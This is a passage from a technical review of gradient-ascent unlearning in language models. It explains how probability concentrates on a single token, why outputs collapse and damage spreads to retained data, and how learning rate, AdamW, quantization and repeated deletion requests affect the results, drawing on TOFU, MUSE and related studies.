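Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for transformers, the many-layered neural networks used as large language models. In logistic regression, a given change in the weights has the same effect on the score throughout the run, but in a transformer the effect depends on the current weights. *H2DF* (2026) proposes a loss that stops pushing once a text reaches a target level, and cautions that limiting the push in its own method does not limit the Jacobian, the set of derivatives that describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to each weight. The same is true of ascent, so a push of at most 1 at the logits can become a large or a small gradient in the weights.

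Toufikuzzaman and colleagues deal with this by assuming a fixed limit $G$ on how strongly the logits can respond to the weights. The same assumption would limit the gradient of plain ascent to at most $\sqrt{2}\,G$. This is tighter than the limit they prove for their own loss, which is at least $G$ times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about $10.4\,G$ for 32,000 tokens. The advantage of their loss is that its gradient becomes exactly zero once the model is uncertain enough about a token.

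They also assume that the logits stay within fixed limits, because transformers rescale their internal values and computers store numbers with finite precision. If so, the loss has a ceiling in practice. With logits between −50 and 50 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it could not exceed about 110. But this ceiling is far too high to protect the model, since giving every token in that vocabulary equal probability results in a loss of only 10.4.

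Near-orthogonality is probably the least realistic assumption. The texts in a forget set share words, grammar and often subject matter, so an update on one affects the others. The condition also gets stricter as the forget set grows. With 400 examples, the permitted overlap is a tenth of what it is with 40. The limit on the number of examples is easier to satisfy, because a language model has billions of weights.

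The theorem also covers only two labels, while language models choose among thousands of tokens. With two labels, any probability taken from one goes to the other, so the theorem can't predict which tokens gain probability in a language model. It doesn't include a retain set, so it can't predict how much ascent damages unrelated text. It shows how far predictions on the forget set move, and Zhang and colleagues rely on experiments to connect that movement with collapse.

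The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps of a fixed size, but in their TOFU experiments Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Small gradients don't necessarily lead to small updates under AdamW, so the slow start in the four-token example may be much shorter in a real run. Zhang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate steadily after the first of ten passes through the forget set. This slows the ascent, but the schedule is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on how much the model has forgotten.

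Still, ascent behaves in much the same way outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires that there be no more examples than trainable weights, but Zhang and colleagues tested ascent on artificial data with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain, using a model with only 128 trainable weights. When the two groups of examples came from different distributions, ascent brought the model's predictions on the forget set very close to those of a retrained model within 1,200 updates, while its predictions on the retain set kept moving further from the retrained model's.

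In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a much faster divergence in a language model. They ran ascent, using one example per update, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model had already been through another unlearning method but still scored 0.982 out of 1 for exact memorisation of the forget set. The loss on the retain set climbed into the hundreds within roughly ten updates. The slow start can therefore be very short even when a model still remembers most of the text.

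Yin and colleagues left ascent out of their main comparison of 14 unlearning methods because it has no stationary point, meaning a set of weights at which the gradient is zero and the updates stop. The gradient with respect to the logits is zero only when $p$ is exactly 1, which is perfect memorisation, the opposite of what ascent is for. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, it has no maximum at which ascent could settle. In a transformer the loss is not convex in the weights, so a run could still get stuck somewhere, but that point would have no particular connection to the retrained model.

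A retain loss can stop the ascent by pulling in the opposite direction, but it doesn't weaken the push on the forget set. Yin and colleagues found that the result depends on whether that pull is strong enough. They tested ascent with a retain loss on Llama 3 models. In the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the correct answers still fared better against competing tokens than in a retrained model. In the 8-billion-parameter model they fared worse than in a retrained model, and word-overlap scores on questions about real authors and world facts dropped to 0.09 or less out of 1.

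## Why the output turns to gibberish and unrelated answers suffer

A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the probability that ascent takes from the target token has to go to other tokens. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example from running ascent on the 10% task of TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Before unlearning, when asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, the model answered that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist. Afterwards it wrote only "always always always always".

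### How one token takes over

An ascent step raises the logit of every other token by that token's current probability. The table continues the four-token example from the previous section, with the other three tokens labelled A, B and C. The last column gives the effective number of choices, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. It would be 4 if all four tokens were equally likely and 1 if the model were certain.

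| Steps taken | Target | A | B | C | Effective number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 0.222 | 0.634 | 0.118 | 0.027 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.820 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.972 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 0.00004 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 1.0 |

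The first step raises A's logit by 0.06 and C's by only 0.01. This makes A more probable, so its logit rises more on the next step. A starts twice as probable as B and ends about 300 times as probable. For the first eight steps, A, B and C all gain probability as the target loses it. After that, A's gains also come from B and C, which both finish well below where they started.

Greedy generation, which always writes the most likely token, would now write A every time it reached this point in the text. If A is still the most likely token after it has been added to the text, the model writes A again, and it keeps repeating A for as long as this holds. A phrase can repeat in the same way if each word makes the next one the most likely and the last word makes the first the most likely again. Sampling from the probabilities doesn't help much at this stage. If A kept a probability of 0.996 at every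 position, the model would still have about a two-in-three chance of writing it 100 times in a row.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. They analysed a simplified model in which the features, the internal numbers that represent the text so far, stay fixed and training changes only the final layer that turns them into logits. One ascent step of effective size $\eta$ then multiplies the probability of token $i$ by

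$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\Delta z_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta z_j}}, \qquad \Delta z_y = -\eta(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\,p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

where $y$ is the penalised token. The denominator is an average of $e^{\Delta z_j}$ over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. A token therefore gains when its own $e^{\Delta z_i}$ is above this average and loses when it is below.

Whatever the starting distribution, the penalised token must lose probability, because its logit is the only one that falls. The most likely of the other tokens must gain probability, because no other logit rises more. Ren and Sutherland also list as a guarantee in their summary that the lost probability goes "largely" to this token, but they prove only that it gains some. They note that in a uniform distribution, all the other tokens gain equally.

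How the other tokens change depends on the distribution. If the leader already holds nearly all the probability, the average is close to the leader's value, and every other token falls below it. The effect is also stronger when the penalised token is already unlikely, because its falling logit then has little weight in the average. The average barely drops, so fewer tokens can stay above it.

In the example with four tokens, penalising the token at 0.90 with one step of size 1 raises the other three slightly, to 0.069, 0.034 and 0.011. If the same step penalises the token at 0.01 instead, that token falls to 0.002 and the most likely token rises from 0.90 to 0.957, but the tokens at 0.06 and 0.03 lose more than half their probability. The most likely token gains almost seven times as much probability as the penalised token loses.

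Ren and Sutherland ran a simulation with 50 possible outputs. When they penalised the most likely one, its probability went to a few other likely outputs and the rest hardly changed. When they penalised one with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely output gained sharply and all the others fell, including some that had been fairly likely. Ren (2025) explains this through the softmax denominator in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that names unlearning as one use of gradient ascent. An update can make a token less probable by lowering its logit or by raising the denominator, and the most efficient way to raise the denominator is to raise the logit of the most likely token.

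The evidence from real language models comes mainly from direct preference optimization (DPO), not from unlearning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 such pairs. They tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings and unrelated sentences.

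Nearly all of these answers became less probable during DPO, and eventually the preferred ones did too. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland added up the log probabilities of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the preferred answers. Over eight passes through the data, this total rose from −113 to −63, faster than the log probability of the preferred answers had risen during ordinary fine-tuning (from −130 to −90).

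They also tested the claim that unlikely targets make the effect worse. Before DPO, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on both the preferred and rejected answers, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began to penalise them. The squeezing was weaker in this copy. After four passes of DPO, its answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. This is better evidence than the falling curves alone, because they changed the supposed cause and observed the predicted result.

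DPO should be milder than gradient ascent alone, which has no rewards to offset its penalties. DPO rewards one answer while penalising another, and its updates weaken once the model separates the two. For a single prediction after the same text, an equal reward and penalty cancel the squeezing exactly. But two answers soon diverge, and the model then predicts their tokens after different text. Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs in this case, using a tiny model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Rewards alone on random sequences made its predictions flatter, whereas equal rewards and penalties on different random sequences made them more peaked.

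Huo, Wang and colleagues (*SPS*, 2026) suspect the same effect in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Longer training did not steadily raise a model's chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts. This evidence is less direct because a success rate can level off for other reasons.

### Whether ascent flattens or sharpens predictions

Ascent can first spread probability more evenly over the vocabulary, as Jang and colleagues conjectured, and then concentrate it through the squeezing effect. In the four-token example, the effective number of choices rises from 1.5 to 2.9 over the first eight steps, then falls to almost exactly 1.

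In DPO, the rejected answer is often improbable from the beginning, so squeezing can start at once. In memorised text, the target token starts out much more probable than the others, so lowering its probability first flattens the distribution. Ascent then continues until the target is improbable, which is when squeezing is strongest.

Either flattening or squeezing could produce the rise in perplexity that Jang and colleagues wanted to explain, because perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct token. If that probability is 0.002, the perplexity is 500, whether the model spreads the remaining 0.998 over thousands of tokens or puts it all on one.

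Their other results fit the two-stage idea fairly well. Their runs stopped earlier than those that end in complete collapse. They also suggested that the most likely token had mostly stayed the same, but this cannot be true of the forgotten passages. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the correct token ranked first in 92% of positions in those passages before unlearning and only 30% afterward, so the most likely token had changed in most positions.

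Ascent probably did more to the smallest model than flatten its predictions. Jang and colleagues compared ascent with a method that flattens predictions by mixing them with a uniform distribution as the model writes. In the 125-million-parameter model, both methods reduced the share of correctly ranked tokens to 27.4%, but the dialogue score was 7.3 after flattening and 2.6 after ascent. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the score was higher after ascent (11.1) than after flattening (6.9). The two methods also generate text differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

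The sample based on a publisher's addresses looks like an intermediate stage in the collapse. After unlearning, the model's continuation contained "BloomsburyPublishersPublishers", which is still related to the page but has started to repeat words.

Li and colleagues tracked how answer probabilities changed during unlearning. Beforehand, they generated varied answers to the TOFU questions and sorted them by their probability under the original model. Another language model rated the most probable answers as closest in meaning to the text to be forgotten. Under gradient ascent, these answers at first became more probable while the exact wording of that text became less probable. Later, the probability of these answers collapsed too.

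A model in the early stage may no longer produce an answer's exact wording but still give the correct fact. Li and colleagues saw this with negative preference optimization (NPO), the method from the previous section whose updates fade. NPO cut the probability of one answer's exact wording from 0.98 to 0.06, but when they asked which language the author wrote in, the model still answered correctly, "She mainly writes in English". *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that suppressing a response completely must shift probability to neighbouring outputs, some with the same meaning. The softmax function requires only that the probability move to other outputs, not that those outputs be similar. Under NPO it stayed on the paraphrases, but ascent eventually pushed it away from them too.

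The simplified theory doesn't explain this later collapse. It predicts that whichever token is most probable will keep gaining probability, so a paraphrase that became the most probable output should have remained so. In a real model, though, the tokens of a paraphrase are often targets elsewhere in the forget set, where ascent lowers their probability.

### How the damage spreads to other prompts

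In the simplified model with fixed features, the effect of shared weights on a different prompt has an exact form. If $h$ stands for the features of the forget-set prompt and $h'$ for those of the other prompt, one ascent step changes the other prompt's logits by

$$\Delta z' = \eta\,(h' \cdot h)\,(p - e_y)$$

Here $p$ is the list of probabilities after the forget-set prompt, and $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. The other prompt receives the same changes as the forget-set prompt, scaled by how much their features overlap. The formula doesn't include the right answer to the other prompt.

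Suppose a retain-set prompt starts with the same four probabilities as before, and the token at 0.90 is again correct. If its logits receive 30% of each change to the forget-set prompt's logits, after 14 steps the correct token has fallen to 0.22 and A has risen to 0.68. A weaker overlap can delay this damage without preventing it. At 10%, the correct token still has 0.75 after 14 steps, but the forget-set prompt's logits keep changing at the full rate, and by step 22 A has overtaken the correct token here too.

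In a full transformer, the features change as well, and the overlap is found by comparing how the two prompts' logits respond to all the weights. According to Ren, how far a badly placed penalty spreads depends on how severe the squeezing is on the penalised example, how similar the two examples are, and how confident the model already is about the other response.

The same formula suggests how one word could become the most likely output after almost any prompt. Suppose the features of all prompts share a component. Through that component, each position in the forget set raises a word's logit by the probability the model gives the word there, and lowers it by 1 if the word is the target. A word that is often the target is therefore pushed down strongly once the model stops predicting it. If a word is never the target, its logit can only rise, slowly at first and then faster as the word becomes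 more probable. This may be how "always" came to replace an answer about a mechanic and a florist, although Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Penalties on ordinary words

The retain and forget sets share many target tokens because both consist largely of common words. In the shortened answer about Al-Kuwaiti's parents, only three of the nine tokens carried facts. If the model has memorised all nine equally well, two thirds of the initial push falls on words such as "was" and "a". The overlap is even larger in TOFU because answers about other authors' parents use much the same sentence pattern with different occupations.

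*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) separated the unwanted words in each answer, such as the city where an author was born, from the general words around them. One method was to hide each word in turn and count it as general if a small language model could guess it. In the experiment described next, ChatGPT labeled the words instead.

They then unlearned 5% of TOFU with NPO. Penalising whole answers reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Penalising only the unwanted words still reduced it by 74%, to about 0.20, and the loss on the general words rose even though the objective didn't penalise them. So direct penalties on ordinary words caused only a small part of the damage here. Much of the rest probably came from changes to weights that the unwanted and general words share. Plain gradient ascent might do more damage, since its updates don't shrink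 as NPO's do.

The damage also depends on the kind of text being forgotten. Jang and colleagues made their 1.3-billion-parameter model forget eight passages at a time from one of eight sources, always with ten passes over the text. Average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.4 points when the passages were company emails and by about 1 point for computer code and software licences. It fell by 2.8 points for medical papers and 4.5 for the background sections of patents. Jang and colleagues suggest that forgetting text with a regular structure does less harm than forgetting plain English, which would make sense if ascent on plain English penalises more of what the model needs for the benchmarks.

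Unlearning court opinions, however, which are plain English, lowered scores by only 1.1 points. The model also remembered them best afterwards, so it had forgotten less. One of the five patent runs was far worse than the others, and without it the average drop for patents would have been 2.9 points.

### Measuring the damage step by step

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* introduces a measure called the G-effect, which estimates how much each update helps or harms performance on a chosen set of data. It is the dot product of two gradients:

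$$e = \nabla_\theta R(D)^\top\, \nabla_\theta L_u(D_f)$$

$L_u$ is the objective that unlearning minimises on the forget set $D_f$, and $R$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the data $D$. A small update with learning rate $\lambda$ changes $R$ by about $-\lambda e$, where $e$ is the G-effect, so a negative G-effect means the loss rises. Successful unlearning needs a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on the data to keep.

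The study ran gradient ascent on the 5% task of TOFU with Llama-2-7B for five passes (about 60 updates). The G-effect on the forget set fell rapidly from about 0 to $-3.5 \times 10^5$. It was also negative on the data to keep, where it followed the same trend at a similar scale. Updates that raised the loss on the forget set therefore raised the loss on the data to keep by a comparable amount.

The study attributes these extreme values to the inverse-confidence factor, $1/p$, which would magnify even a slight conflict between forgetting a token and keeping other abilities. But as the previous section showed, the push on the logits grows only as $1-p$.

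That smaller growth may be enough to account for the figures. With ascent, the G-effect on the forget set is minus the squared length of the gradient. The push grows 99-fold as a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so its square grows about 9,800-fold. If nothing else changed, a G-effect of −36, which would look like zero on the study's graph, would become about $-3.5 \times 10^5$.

The most harmful updates came between steps 20 and 40, after which the G-effect returned to near zero. The model stayed damaged because the harm adds up over the run and later updates did not reverse it.

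The study also calculated the G-effect separately for different parts of the network. It was much larger in the early layers than in the middle and late ones, and almost zero in the embedding layer, which turns input tokens into numbers. The study concludes that ascent distorts general knowledge held in the early layers. The G-effect can't confirm this, because it shows where the gradients are large, not what knowledge a layer holds. Changes to early layers also pass through all the later ones, which could amplify their effect.

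Unlike in the other layers, the G-effect in the output layer, which produces the logits, stayed large to the end of the run. This layer's gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, multiplied by the features, so it can stay large as long as the loss gradient does. In the earlier layers, the gradient also depends on how strongly the logits respond to those layers' weights, and that response may have faded as the network broke down. The study suggests that by then the output layer was only scaling its values to raise the loss further.

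However, when the study controlled the extent of unlearning, even plain gradient ascent could cause more forgetting than damage.

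## How collapse depends on learning rate, data quantity and repetition

The damage from gradient ascent depends on how far it moves the model's weights. The learning rate, the amount of text to forget and the number of separate deletion requests all affect that distance, some more simply than others.

### A collapse measured on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tracked gradient ascent throughout training on TOFU. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, batches of 32 questions and ten passes through the forget set, and averaged the results over five random seeds. With 20 questions per author, ten passes give about 12 updates to forget 1% of the authors, 62 for 5% and 125 for 10%.

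On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth update, when the model had seen each question about five times, and then fell sharply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality rose at first but peaked below 0.05, the threshold for meaningful forgetting, and then dropped to extremely small values. Model utility on the 5% task quickly fell to zero.

Forget quality falls because it measures how similar the model is to the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues explain that ascent may at first bring the model closer to the retrained one, but eventually moves it further and further away.

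Suppose the original model gives the correct answer to a question an average probability of 0.60 per token and the wrong answers 0.15, for a truth ratio of 0.25. The retrained model, whose answers are mostly guesses, gives them 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9. After a few gradient ascent updates, the original model's probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.24, and the ratio of 0.8 is close to the retrained model's. After a few more, they might be 0.001 and 0.01. The ratio is then 10, which is further from 0.9 than the original 0.25 was, even proportionally, and the statistical test counts a difference in either direction.

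The size of the drop also depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions is 0.5, the p-value is about 0.0001 with 40 questions, but about $5 \times 10^{-33}$ with 300, the most that Zhang and colleagues used for this measure. So the much smaller p-values on the larger tasks don't necessarily mean those models were in a worse state.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model after every update on the 1% task, but only once per pass (every 6 or 12 updates) on the larger ones. Ascent was below 0.05 at every test on the larger tasks, but it could have reached 0.05 between tests if it peaked as briefly as it did on the 1% task.

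*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* reports a much milder run on the same benchmark. Llama-2-7B kept nearly all its model utility (0.633, down from 0.635), and its word overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 0.99 to 0.49, still above the retrained model's 0.41. Forget quality was only 0.014. The smaller Phi-1.5 showed the same pattern, with a forget quality of 0.021. So ascent can fail the forget-quality test without any sign of collapse, and running it longer risks the outcome that Zhang and colleagues saw.

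### Learning rate

Jang and colleagues tried several learning rates on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. In each run, they used ten updates to make the model forget 32 passages, and they repeated every setting with three random selections of passages. High rates made the model forget faster but substantially lowered its benchmark scores. Low rates preserved the scores, but the model still remembered too much after ten updates. They settled on $5 \times 10^{-5}$ as the best compromise.

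This experiment fixed the number of updates rather than the amount of forgetting. In the main runs at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the same model needed 13 to 15 updates to reach the forgetting threshold, so ten would have been too few even at the chosen rate. A lower rate might have reached the threshold with more updates, but the experiment doesn't show whether this would have damaged the model less than fewer, larger steps.

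There is some reason to expect the learning rate to make little difference, because when steps are small, halving the rate and doubling the number of steps produces almost the same series of models. In their experiments on artificial data, Zhang and colleagues similarly expected the rate to change how many steps a method needs to get closest to the retrained model, but not the trade-off between forgetting and keeping. They still had to choose the rate for gradient ascent carefully to keep it stable for 2,000 steps. It was 10 times lower than the rate for NPO on one dataset and 500 times lower on the other.

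Very large steps can damage the model in ways the gradient does not predict, because a gradient is accurate only near the weights at which it was computed. Small steps also make it easier to stop near the best point. On the 1% task of TOFU, the whole improvement took six updates, so at twice the learning rate it might have taken only three.

### How AdamW changes the size of a step

In the plain version of gradient ascent, a larger gradient means a larger step. This is much less true of AdamW, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues used on TOFU. Leaving out weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight, its update is

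$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m_t$ is a running average of a weight's gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gradients are those of the negated loss.

At AdamW's first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so every weight with a gradient well above $\epsilon$ moves by the learning rate $\lambda$. If all the gradients were 100 times larger, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ would both grow 100-fold and the step would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues call AdamW "scale-invariant" for this reason. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 to make ascent gentler therefore changes almost nothing, whereas a learning rate ten times lower makes the steps ten times shorter.

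This removes much of the slow start described earlier. Suppose AdamW, with its usual settings, receives a constant gradient for 20 steps and then one 99 times larger, which matches the growth in the push as a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The next step is shorter, at 0.55 times the learning rate, because the jump raises the average of the squared gradients enough to outweigh the rise in the average gradient. The steps then lengthen to about 1.3 times the learning rate. The model therefore moves at a fairly even pace and can start to lose memorised text within a few updates.

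AdamW also evens out how far different weights move, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves as far as one with a large steady gradient. Some of the weights that change most may therefore have little to do with the forget set, which could spread the damage more widely. Weights whose gradients keep changing sign move much less, because the running average of their gradients stays near zero.

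### When small changes disappear

Researchers usually keep the learning rate low to protect the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the peak rates in three benchmarks: $10^{-5}$ in MUSE, as low as $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in TOFU, and as low as $10^{-8}$ in RWKU. The original training of Llama 3 8B peaked at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Zhang and colleagues suspected that such low rates leave the weights so close to their original values that the forgotten text could come back.

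They tested this with quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Many people quantize models before using them, and it requires neither the forget set nor further training. The table shows results for the *Harry Potter* novels in MUSE. The first pair of columns measures how much of the text the model can continue word for word, and the second measures how well it answers questions about related material it should still know. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

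| Model | Forgotten text, full precision | Forgotten text, 4-bit | Kept knowledge, full precision | Kept knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent with KL retain loss | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |

Ascent with a KL retain loss seemed to reduce the model's recall to the retrained model's level. But when its weights were rounded to 4 bits, the model could again recite nearly as much as the quantized original. Across all the methods with a retain loss, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

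Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain this by the spacing between the values that a quantized weight can take. With $N$ bits, the spacing is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum is over a group of weights. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the spacing is 0.01 with 4 bits and 0.000625 with 8 bits. Fifty updates of AdamW at $10^{-5}$ move a weight by roughly 0.0005 if they all go the same way. At 4 bits, only about 5% of weights would then round to a different value, compared with 80% at 8 bits.

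A weight already near a rounding boundary can cross it with a change much smaller than the spacing, and it then jumps by the full 0.01. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete, because they write that a change has to exceed the spacing to survive. Rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones, and the formula alone can't predict how much knowledge will return.

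After ascent alone, the model recalls nothing before or after quantization, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this apparent success on the test misleading because the model had lost all its abilities. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports the same pattern on MUSE. All four forgetting scores stayed at 0.00 for ascent alone, while three of the four rose by 7 to 29 points for ascent with a retain loss. More surprisingly, the NPO model had collapsed as badly as the ascent model at full precision, yet rounding restored some of what it should have kept. So even changes small enough for 4-bit rounding to partly undo can make a model useless.

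A very low learning rate can thus make unlearning look safer than it is. If a model keeps its abilities only because its weights have hardly moved, it may also still contain the text it was meant to forget. These experiments don't test this directly for ascent alone, which collapsed on both MUSE datasets. But the effect of quantization depends on how far the weights have moved, regardless of the method, so the risk should be similar. Many updates at a low rate could still move the weights far.

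Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried the opposite remedy, using learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and updating only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. For ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, this kept the model's knowledge of the novels low after 4-bit rounding (4.8, compared with 33.7 without the remedy). But even before rounding, its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 35.1% to 0.2%, and its TriviaQA score fell from 6.7 to 0.

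### How much text the model must forget

Jang and colleagues also varied the number of passages to forget at once, from 1 to 128. They continued each run until the model met the forgetting threshold. Every update used all the passages, because smaller batches had damaged general ability more. The table shows average benchmark accuracy over five random selections of passages, with the lowest and highest runs in parentheses.

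| Passages at once | 125M model | 1.3B model | 2.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 43.2 (42.1–43.7) | 49.4 (48.6–50.3) | 51.8 (51.3–52.2) |
| 4 | 39.2 (36.2–41.5) | 49.1 (48.4–49.9) | 51.3 (49.3–52.8) |
| 8 | 38.7 (35.5–42.0) | 49.0 (46.3–50.5) | 51.2 (49.0–52.5) |
| 32 | 39.9 (35.9–42.0) | 49.7 (47.6–50.6) | 51.9 (50.9–52.4) |
| 128 | 35.9 (35.1–36.7) | 44.1 (39.7–48.0) | 44.4 (34.8–50.2) |

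The smallest model lost about four points after unlearning only four passages. The two larger models held up well with 32 passages but lost about six and eight points with 128. With 128, the loss depended heavily on which passages were chosen, ranging from 2.1 to 17.5 points across runs of the largest model. In the worst run, its Lambada score fell from 62.2% to 0.4%.

Part of this spread may come from overshooting. The largest model counted as having forgotten once it predicted no more than 34% of the tokens in the passages. Jang and colleagues could stop only between updates, and a single update could carry the model well below that threshold. The worst run ended at 16.5%, while the three best ended between 29% and 31.5%. But the second-worst run, which lost 13.6 points, ended at 31.1%, so overshooting can't explain all of the spread.

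The number of updates doesn't explain the damage either. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed an average of 13.8 updates to forget 32 passages but 7.4 to forget 128. Averaging the gradients of many passages may cause the damage because it cancels out what is particular to each passage and keeps what they share, which is mostly ordinary language. Suppose each passage's gradient consists of a shared part and an unrelated individual part of the same length. The individual part is then 18% as long as the shared part in the average over 32 passages, and 9% as long in the average over 128. Jang and colleagues did not test this idea.

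TOFU's results don't easily separate the effect of data quantity from that of the number of updates, because with a fixed number of passes, forgetting ten times as many authors also means ten times as many updates.

The type of text also matters, but the comparison in the previous section gave every source ten updates, whether or not the model had already forgotten the passages. The extraction likelihood ended at 0.6% or less for seven of the eight sources, far below the threshold of 5.7%, but was still 12.1% for court opinions. Some of the damage from patents may therefore come from updates made after the model had forgotten them. However, company emails must also have received updates after the model had forgotten them, and they did the least damage.

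Results also varied a lot within each source. The five runs on web pages ended with average accuracies between 45.7% and 49.9%, a range about as wide as the gap between the best and worst sources' averages. With only five runs per source, the ranking of sources could easily change.

### Successive deletion requests

In practice, deletion requests arrive one after another. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out that each new deletion must not undo earlier ones, without access to the data they removed, and that small losses can add up.

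Jang and colleagues found that unlearning passages in several smaller groups did less harm than unlearning them all at once. They split the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and ran ascent on each group in turn until the model met the threshold. Average accuracy barely fell, and the earlier groups stayed forgotten. The later groups needed only one or two updates each. Ascent on the first group had apparently removed much of the model's ability to reproduce the others, perhaps because the passages were similar.

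Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on ten books from Project Gutenberg, then tried to make each model forget one book at a time. The table shows the results of gradient ascent alone. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored here from 0 to 1, and MT-Bench rates a model's conversation out of 10.

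| Books forgotten | Llama MMLU | Llama MT-Bench | Mistral MMLU | Mistral MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 8.2 | 0.61 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 8.2 | 0.60 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 8.2 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 7.8 | 0.61 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 7.4 | not tested | not tested |

The two models broke down in opposite ways. Mistral's conversation score fell sharply over the first three books while its MMLU score stayed the same, and then both scores dropped to zero. Llama's MMLU score fell below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but it could still hold a conversation. It may have lost both some of its knowledge and the ability to answer in the required format.

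Whether Llama collapsed depends on the definition. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* defines collapse as giving one output a probability close to 1 in almost every context. Llama clearly doesn't meet that definition, since it still scores 7.4 on MT-Bench, even though it has lost most of its MMLU score.

Lowering the learning rate partway through unlearning did not prevent further damage. Dou and colleagues cut it from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ after the fifth book for Llama and after the third for Mistral. Mistral's scores fell to zero on the next book, and Llama's MMLU score continued to decline.

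*FIT to Forget* (2026) also found severe damage when Llama 3 8B received up to 300 deletion requests. It measured forgetting and retained ability on scales where a model trained only on the data to keep scores 1.00. Ascent alone scored 0.00 on both at the first check, after 60 requests, and at every later check. After 300 requests, the model scored 24% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, and 0% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The comparison model scored 66% and 59%.

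The stopping rule probably explains much of why Jang and colleagues saw so little harm. They stopped training on each group of passages as soon as it met the threshold, which limited the later groups to one or two updates. Dou and colleagues always made one full pass through each book. *Pride and Prejudice*, the fifth book, has about 120,000 words, or roughly 800 excerpts of 200 tokens, so one pass takes about 400 batches of two excerpts. Each group in Jang and colleagues' experiment contained only 32 excerpts of that length.

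There was also much less memorized text to remove from the books. Jang and colleagues chose passages that their models could recite at length, whereas Llama's continuations of the first book scored only 0.15 out of 1 for word overlap with the original even before unlearning, compared with 0.14 for books it was supposed to keep. A threshold like the one Jang and colleagues used would probably have ended the run early.

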